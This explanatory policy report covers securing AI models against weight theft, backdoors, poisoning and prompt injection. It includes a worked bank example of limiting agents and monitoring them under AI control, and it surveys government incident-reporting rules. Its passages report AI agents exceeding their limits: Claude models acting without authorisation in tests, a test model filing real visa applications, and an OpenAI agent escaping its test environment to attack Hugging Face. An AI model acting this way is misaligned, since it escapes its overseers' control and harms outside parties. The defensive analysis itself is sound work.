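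The simplest safeguard is to give fewer people access. If each of 100 people had an independent 0.1% chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, and any of them could succeed alone, the chance of a theft that year would be about 9.5%. With 20 people, it would be about 2%. If copying the weights also required approval from two of those 20, two of them would have to attempt the theft in the same year, which has about a 0.02% chance. The real figure is higher because a foreign intelligence service could recruit both. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some insisted on a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

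Developers can also make staff use the weights through a program that doesn't allow copying, and store activity logs where nobody can edit them. Logs help identify a thief but can't undo the theft. These measures don't work well against a chief executive who can order an exception.

The ideas behind a model are harder to guard than its weights because researchers carry them in their heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, identified 44 ways these ideas can leak. Their experts thought that routes such as recruiting an employee were highly feasible even for weak attackers. Staff can also give ideas away by accident, at a conference or over dinner. The top two levels of protection could mean restricting researchers' travel and whom they talk to, which might cause some of them to leave.

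### Independent audits

An outside auditor can check whether a developer follows its own rules, for example by comparing the list of people with access to the weights against the logs. With enough access, the auditor could also check whether the developer has reached SL3. But an audit in March doesn't cover access that the company grants in June, and auditors who can only question a model would probably miss a secret loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger's testers did. One way to test an audit is to hide a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and see whether the auditors find it.

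AI developers often choose their own auditors. After Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests in 2026, Anthropic partly blamed its own operational security and planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). An independent review is better than an internal one, but an auditor that wants to be chosen again has some reason to soften its criticism.

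### A bank with three systems on one model

Even a careful developer can't promise that its model hasn't been compromised, so organisations that use it need their own plans. Imagine a bank with two million customers. It uses an AI assistant to answer their questions on its website, a coding agent to help its programmers, and an automated check to score payments for fraud. The bank bought these products from three firms in different years, and nobody noticed that all three products run on the same closed model.

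The bank first needs to list its AI systems, recording for each one the model and version, the company that hosts it, the software libraries and networks in between, the data the system can read and the actions it can take. The most useful entry is how long the bank can manage without the system. This might be several days for the assistant, two weeks for the coding agent and a few minutes for the fraud check, so most of the money for backups should go to the fraud check. The list will soon be out of date unless the bank's contracts require suppliers to report changes to the model or the host. It will also miss any chatbot that employees use without permission.

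### Limiting what each system can do

Rescorla's advice to assume that the model will misbehave applies to all three systems, and his description of how an agent works shows where to put the limits. The model can act only by sending a request to an ordinary program around it, which looks up the account or sends the e-mail and returns the result. Fixed rules that the bank writes into this program still apply when a planted instruction has changed the model's requests.

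For the customer assistant, the program takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the model, and opens only that customer's account. An attacker who hijacks 100 conversations reaches at most 100 customers' records. If the assistant had access to the whole database, one hijacked conversation could expose all two million. The assistant may prepare a payment, but the customer has to approve the amount and recipient on a separate screen.

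The coding agent reads public web pages, so outsiders can write text that it will read. The bank therefore gives it a copy of the code that contains no passwords or customer records, and lets it propose changes but not release them. A programmer and a model from another developer review any change that affects logins or payments. The fraud check can hold a payment but can't override fixed rules, such as one that holds every transfer above $10,000 to a new recipient.

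These limits don't prevent harm from actions the bank allows. The assistant can still give bad advice, and a backdoor in the fraud check could let through thousands of small thefts. Banerjee and Aarne recommend watching models in real time and blocking suspicious behaviour, an approach called AI control. The bank could have a second system check a sample of decisions each day. Small thefts would then show up as a pattern, though perhaps only after the bank had lost a lot of money.

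### Working without the model

On a normal day, the fraud check scores 300,000 payments and sends the 600 most suspicious to 20 analysts, who examine 30 each. If the model fails, the bank's fixed rules might flag 3,000, five times as many as the analysts can handle. The bank has to decide in advance whether to hold all 3,000, examine only the largest, or borrow staff from another department. If it leaves the decision until the model fails, honest customers may wait days for their money.

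Staff need to practise working without the AI, because people forget how to follow a written procedure. Analysts who joined after the bank automated its checks may never have judged a payment without seeing the model's score. The bank could switch the model off for them one afternoon every quarter and measure the backlog. For 20 analysts, this would take 40 working days of their time a year. Programmers can work without the agent one day a month. They will write less code on those days, but they will keep the skills to read and repair what the agent wrote.

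### Switching it off and going back

A duty manager should be able to shut down the model at any hour, including nights and weekends, without anyone else's approval or fear of punishment for a false alarm. Suppose that closing the customer assistant overnight costs $50,000 in extra telephone staff, while leaving a compromised one running could cost $5 million. Closing it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of compromise is above 1%.

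Switching off the fraud check, however, leaves payments less protected, so the manager must be able to change to the fixed rules at the same moment. In both cases the bank should also cancel the system's passwords and keys, or a thief who has copied them can keep using them. A second person should approve the restart. Attackers may also learn to cause false alarms, so the bank needs to record each one and look for a pattern.

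Returning to an earlier version of the model is often the fastest repair. A bank that runs an open-weight model can keep a signed copy of the old version. A bank that uses a closed model depends on the supplier, which may have withdrawn the old version, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it available for an agreed period. The bank also has to restore earlier versions of the instructions, software libraries and any notes the assistant has saved, since any of these may be the source of the fault. An older model may be less resistant to prompt injection, and it may contain the same backdoor if the developer trained both versions on the same poisoned data.

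### Which past work to trust

Good records could help the bank avoid the wholesale rewriting in the 2028 story. The bank should keep a log that the model can't alter and, for every output, record the time, the model version, the input and who approved the result.

If the supplier announces that the coding agent was compromised for 13 weeks, the log might list 2,600 changes from that period, including 260 that affected logins or payments. Programmers should re-examine all 260. For the other 2,340, they could begin with a random sample of 300. Any flaws in the sample could show them where to look next. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that under 1% of the 2,340 were flawed, but that still allows for about 20 flawed changes.

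To check past fraud decisions, the bank can run the same payments through a different model and examine the cases where the two disagree. To check the assistant's past answers, it can search the saved conversations for wrong advice and contact the customers who received it. Because these conversations are also a target for thieves, the bank should encrypt them and delete them after a fixed time, even though this limits how far back an investigation can go.

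### What a second supplier is worth

The bank could also pay a second supplier to take over when the first one fails. Suppose each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But two suppliers may rent machines from the same cloud company or use the same software library. If *p* is each supplier's yearly chance of failure and *c* is the share of failures with a cause that stops both, then:

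chance that both fail = *c* × *p* + ((1 − *c*) × *p*)²

If a fifth of failures are shared, the chance of both suppliers failing at once is 0.2 × 0.02 + (0.8 × 0.02)² = 0.0043, or about 0.43%. The formula applies only if both suppliers are equally reliable, a shared cause always stops both, and all other failures are independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail in a year | Improvement on one supplier |
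|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 50 times |
| 10% | 0.23% | about 9 times |
| 20% | 0.43% | about 5 times |
| 50% | 1.01% | about 2 times |

These figures slightly understate the value of independence, because two suppliers that fail in the same year will rarely fail on the same day unless they share a cause. At 20%, shared causes already account for 94% of the risk. The bank should therefore choose a second supplier with a different cloud, network company and model developer, even if that supplier is slightly less reliable.

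If losing every model for a week would cost $10 million, the average yearly loss falls from $200,000 with one supplier to about $43,000 with two. The bank could therefore justify spending up to about $157,000 a year on the second supplier, including testing. It might reasonably pay more to avoid a loss that could ruin it. The bank also needs the backup supplier to guarantee capacity, because thousands of other customers may switch to it at the same time.

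Adding a second supplier can make a data leak more likely. If both suppliers hold the bank's data and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 3.6%, again assuming that 20% of each supplier's risk comes from events that affect both. The bank can avoid most of the added risk by sending the backup supplier only invented test data until it needs the backup.

### Current practice and cost

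Expert judgement suggests that organisations are adopting AI much faster than they are preparing for attacks on it. In 2024 RAND listed seven priorities for developers, including programmes against insider threats, simulated attacks by outside testers and fewer copies of model weights. It found that none was widely used, though all were feasible within a year. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues wrote that companies, governments and civil society had still not adopted systematic security practices for AI. Neither study measured how many ordinary firms rehearse for an outage or keep a second supplier.

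One reason for the delay is that the precautions take time. In the bank's case, if reviewing a sensitive change takes an hour and the agent proposes 20 a week, the reviews occupy half of one programmer's time. Customers have to approve payments that an unrestricted assistant could make for them. Rosen expects that stronger isolation and tighter limits on staff access could slow developers' work on new models, which is hard to accept while competitors carry on.

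Gekker and colleagues also ranked measures by value for money. They put a shared library of security tools and guidance first, standards for outside attack tests second and plans for responding to incidents third. In their ranking by importance, rules for what agents may do came third. Some of the paper's contributors have a financial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which sells attack tests and audits, and one co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Incident plans and limits on agents are still sensible for an organisation that buys nothing from either company.

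A village clinic that can't afford a second supplier or a team of auditors can still keep a paper list of the week's appointments, stop its AI assistant from sending patient records by e-mail, and decide who on staff may switch it off.

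## How governments prepare

A government can collect reports from many victims of compromised AI systems, compare them with what its intelligence agencies know, and warn everyone else. A single clinic can decide who may switch off its AI assistant, but it can't see whether a fault in the assistant also affects a thousand other clinics. A government can also require developers to protect their models, if the law gives it that power. By December 2026 the European Union had such a law, while the United States relied mostly on voluntary promises from companies. The newest US guidance on AI incidents left out most of the ways an outsider can compromise a model.

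### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

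The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. ("Super intelligence" is the government's new name for AI.) It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning doesn't have the force of law. The task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. In mid-November he was still describing progress on national standards for these reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

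The day after Michael got the job, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The practices apply when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The company should then save the evidence, shut down the activity, strengthen its controls before restarting, and tell the affected parties, the government and the public.

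A footnote excludes incidents caused mainly by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because the agent was then following an attacker's instructions. The hijacked Gemini assistant and the poisoned coding agent in the 2028 story would fall outside the definition and count as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, for which NIST has older guidance. The distinction makes sense for researchers studying why agents misbehave, but a company that has just found its agent sending files to a stranger may not know on the first day whether the agent was following a planted instruction. It would be safer to report what the agent did before establishing the cause.

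Many of the practices would still help against outside attackers. They include giving agents as little access as possible, limiting the websites they can reach, watching for hidden copies of the weights, and rehearsing a shutdown. Another is a channel for outsiders to report problems, which is useful because an outsider discovered the misuse by Anthropic's contractors in April.

### The White House Accord

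On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

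These commitments are tied to dates rather than incidents. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committee meet by then. None of these deadlines had passed at the time of the meeting, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would keep their promises.

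Each company can choose its own auditor, and the Accord doesn't specify a common way of testing, so two companies could pass audits that looked for different things. The Accord also focuses on models that break into other systems unexpectedly. Monitoring for this might catch a hijacked agent or some backdoors, but it probably wouldn't catch a coding agent that hides small security flaws in otherwise normal work.

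### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

An earlier measure, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, binds federal agencies but is voluntary for developers. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, so a developer that refuses can still release its model.

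According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and "an emerging attack vector". The classified test reflects the concern with AI as a weapon. It measures what a model could do to other systems, so a model with a backdoor could get the same score as a clean one.

The order also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws found by AI, removes duplicates, checks which flaws are real and helps get repairs to the people who need them. Participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle could also help find compromised models, though it wasn't designed to. If one coding agent were leaving similar flaws in hundreds of companies' software, the reports might all arrive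 at Gold Eagle. Somebody could then notice the pattern if the reports recorded which agent had written the code.

### The missing information-sharing centre

Banks, hospitals and other industries already exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described it as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A private association had meanwhile launched a body with the same name, separate from the one the government proposed, according to AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

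A shared centre could make attacks much easier to notice. Suppose a spy agency tries the same method against six developers, and each has an independent 30% chance of detecting it. A developer working alone learns of the attack 30% of the time. If all six share what they find, the chance that at least one detects it and can warn the others is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. The benefit is smaller if the developers use similar defences, because they would tend to miss the same attacks.

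Banerjee and Aarne point out that the Action Plan's version would serve industries that use AI but not the companies that develop it. They would add the leading developers, the large cloud companies, the NSA and the FBI. They also want explicit legal protection for developers that discuss attacks such as data poisoning, since competition law might otherwise treat the details as sensitive business information. Developers already share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but the government doesn't take part.

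IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres. IT-ISAC is one of them, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its proposal would probably be quicker, and hospitals would not have to join another body. They could keep receiving warnings through their own centre while developers and intelligence agencies shared technical details in a smaller group.

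Any centre needs a sound legal basis. A 2015 law protects companies that exchange warnings, and without it some defensive monitoring might break wiretapping rules. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the administration's plans for AI security rely heavily on such voluntary cooperation. Yet Congress has repeatedly extended the law for only short periods. FDD (2026), another think tank, wants a long-term renewal instead. As of November 2026, the law was due to expire in December. A company's lawyers will hesitate to approve a permanent system for sharing secrets if the protection may end within weeks.

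### Rehearsing an attack

CISA published a playbook for AI security incidents in January 2025. Its process for sharing information is voluntary, so nobody has to report an attack (CISA, 2025). A bank whose AI assistant was hijacked could use a checklist to tell CISA what happened, how staff noticed, and which systems and users were affected. The playbook also explains what CISA may do with the information.

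Two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through their response to an imagined crisis, shaped the playbook. Microsoft hosted the first near Washington in June 2024, and Scale AI hosted the second, about an attack on the financial sector, in San Francisco that September. About 150 AI specialists from government and industry contributed to the work, according to *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025). The main product was a better procedure for sharing information. A discussion can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to call the victim, but it can't show whether a company's defences would stop a real intruder.

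An older exercise, Eligible Receiver, did test real defences. In 1997, an NSA team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and American infrastructure. Banerjee and Aarne report that the defences were inadequate even against these fairly simple methods. The results led to the creation of what eventually became US Cyber Command. The exercise did not involve AI, but it shows why a government might pay people to attack its own side, since officials who had ignored written warnings could hardly ignore a team that had broken in.

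### What the government has done with the IAPS recommendations

Banerjee and Aarne's report for IAPS recommends an exercise of this kind for AI. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into a developer's network, while private specialists, given access, would try to corrupt a model. Separating the tasks makes sense because few people are expert in both. The specialists would attack copies of the training system, since poisoning a real training run could ruin a model that cost millions of dollars. They would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages over later rounds until the defenders could reliably stop their attacks.

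The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or a critical infrastructure designation. Banerjee and Aarne admit that they don't know how to test poisoning of public web data, because the effect may appear only after training is complete. A compromise that takes less compute would be to poison a small model's data and follow the model through every later stage, though the result might not carry over to a large one.

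They also want NIST to extend RAND's security levels to cover tampering as well as theft. The first set of standards would defend against about ten professionals with up to $1 million, the second against about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and the third against 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion. NIST has published useful material on attacks, including a 2025 catalogue of poisoning and prompt injection methods, but the catalogue doesn't specify how much protection a developer needs against each kind of attacker.

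Their last recommendation is for three research programmes, on detecting tampered models, securing the computers used to train models, and safely using models that may be compromised. The programmes would run through agencies such as IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services, and would hire researchers unwilling to leave their jobs as part-time managers.

| IAPS recommendation | Closest government step | Still missing |
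|---|---|---|
| Government-led attack exercises | Classified tests of models' hacking ability | Attempts to break into developers and poison models |
| NIST security frameworks | The ten practices of October 2026 | Graded standards against tampering |
| AI-ISAC | Proposed in July 2025, under discussion in February 2026 | Developers as members, and legal protection for them |
| Research programmes | IARPA's existing TrojAI programme on hidden backdoors | The three new programmes |

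The government has also begun testing some models before release. TechTarget's *News brief* reports an arrangement for NIST's AI centre to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cybersecurity threats. Officials could use this early access to look for tampering if they also had the training records and could examine the weights. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that asking the finished model questions would probably not be enough.

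### Laws that require a report

California and the European Union already oblige some developers to report incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
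| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of leading models | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law counts the theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. This is a large gap, because a developer would not have to report a foreign spy who copied the weights and hurt nobody under that heading. The law does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, so outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, but it will be too late and too general to warn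 anyone about an attack in progress.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable models to protect both the model and the buildings and machines it runs on. It applies to American and Chinese companies if they offer their models in the EU. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which gives them two days to make an initial report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. A company that signed the Code could therefore have to report a theft in San Francisco to the EU within five days, even if it never had to report it to California's government.

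The Code exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download. This is reasonable for theft, since a thief gains little from a model weaker than a free one, but less reasonable for tampering, because a hospital's weaker model can still harm patients if someone corrupts it. A separate part of the Act requires AI used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or running essential services, to resist attacks including data poisoning, but these duties don't apply yet.

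Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million, enough to justify a serious security programme. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests for information, so outsiders can't easily tell how often it makes them.

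### Britain, and a line to Beijing

Britain has no comparable law for leading models. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' agreement, and its cybersecurity agency issues advice with allies. TechTarget reports that Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand urged "careful adoption" of AI agents and advised organisations not to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. In June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies also urged business leaders to install security updates faster and rehearse their response to incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Five Eyes Agencies Urge Leaders to Strengthen Cyber Resilience in AI Era*. The advice is sensible, but organisations face no penalty for ignoring it.

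None of this does much to discourage a state from attacking. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI first in importance. A threat of sanctions or retaliation deters a government only if it expects to be identified. Identifying the attacker is difficult when poisoned data comes from an anonymous web page and its effect appears months later. It is easier after a network break-in. The United States named Russia's SVR as responsible for the SolarWinds attack four months after the attack was discovered.

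In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. It could help after an accident. If an American AI agent escaped a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack and help stop it. The channel would be much less useful after deliberate sabotage, because the state responsible has a strong reason to deny it. It also works only if both governments are willing to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

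### Voluntary or binding

The case for voluntary measures is strongest for technical details, because AI security changes quickly and a regulation that prescribed today's filters might be obsolete before it took effect. Companies may also talk more openly to officials who can't punish them. Anthropic reported the visa applications without a law requiring it to.

But voluntary disclosure has been uneven. After an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, companies disclosed other breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. CNA notes that some became public only after independent researchers found them. TechTarget reports that when the White House asked technology companies about AI and cybersecurity, some hesitated to share sensitive information. This reluctance is understandable, since a report may bring a company bad publicity and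 lawsuits while most of the benefit goes to others.

A reasonable compromise would be to require developers to report a few kinds of incident but leave the choice of defences largely to them. The law could require a developer to tell the government within a few days if someone stole its models' weights, altered a model without permission or poisoned its training data. It could bar the use of that report in a lawsuit but keep the developer liable for the harm itself. Banerjee and Aarne favour voluntary security standards, but suggest that government buyers could use them as benchmarks. That would press companies that want federal contracts to meet the standards, without regulating other companies.

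### Secrecy or disclosure

Governments also have to decide how much to tell the public. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of attack exercises so that spies can't use them as a guide, and share anonymous lessons among the companies. Classifying the results is prudent while a flaw remains unfixed, but it is harder to defend when the public has relied on the model for months and nobody outside the government knows it failed a test.

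Disclosing in stages can resolve much of this conflict. A company could tell affected customers and the government within hours, so they can change passwords or switch to another model. It could publish a short warning for everyone else within days and the technical details once a repair is available. For a poisoned model, even the short warning should give the dates and versions affected, because customers can't identify suspect work without them. If the company can't repair the model, it should withdraw it, since silence would leave customers exposed indefinitely.

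### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

The United States recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including energy, banking and emergency services. AI isn't a separate sector, although many AI providers fall under information technology. Official recognition can bring practical help, such as closer contact with security agencies, but also new obligations. A 2022 law required the cybersecurity agency CISA to write rules under which infrastructure operators would have to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours.

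Supporters of designating AI as critical infrastructure can point to the growing number of essential services that depend on the same few models. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI systems to increasingly resemble critical infrastructure as they become central to weapons and defence. Opponents can argue that most uses of AI aren't urgent, so protecting all of them like power stations would waste money, and that large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than smaller competitors.

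Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This is simpler than designating AI as a whole, and it suits physical attacks such as those in Berlin and the Gulf. It does not address a backdoor in an AI system, which works equally well in any data centre that runs the system.

Governments would do better to start from the service that needs protecting, such as ambulance dispatch, and count any model it depends on as critical. European financial regulators already do something similar under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Banks and insurers keep registers of their outside technology suppliers, so supervisors can see how many firms depend on each one. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If hospitals and power companies kept similar registers that included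 the AI model behind each product, a government could find shared dependencies before an attacker did.

### A smaller CISA

CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. In March of that year, DHS abolished a council where companies and officials had discussed threats to infrastructure. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived only in mid-2026, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says the new council lacks the liability protection that companies valued most in the old one. Executives may therefore share little information at its meetings.

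CISA has kept working despite the cuts. It helped write the October practices, helps run Gold Eagle and issued an alert on 30 November about attackers who use AI agents. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA had responded to numerous such incidents, though the agency didn't say how many. This work is evidence against the claim that the cuts have crippled CISA, but it doesn't show how the agency would cope with a much larger attack.

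Helping hundreds of victims at once takes far more experts than writing guidance. Suppose a tenth of the 2,188 organisations in the TeamPCP archive had asked CISA for help, and each needed two people for three days, or about 1,300 person-days in total. A team of 100 could finish in 13 working days, but a team cut by a third would need nearly 20. In the extra week, a thief could keep using stolen keys at the organisations still waiting.

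Private security firms could do part of the work, and large companies would probably hire them. Rural hospitals and local utilities have less money and would depend more on the government. A reserve of outside specialists, with contracts and security checks completed in advance, would cost less than employing the same number permanently. CISA would still need enough staff of its own to decide which victims to help first.
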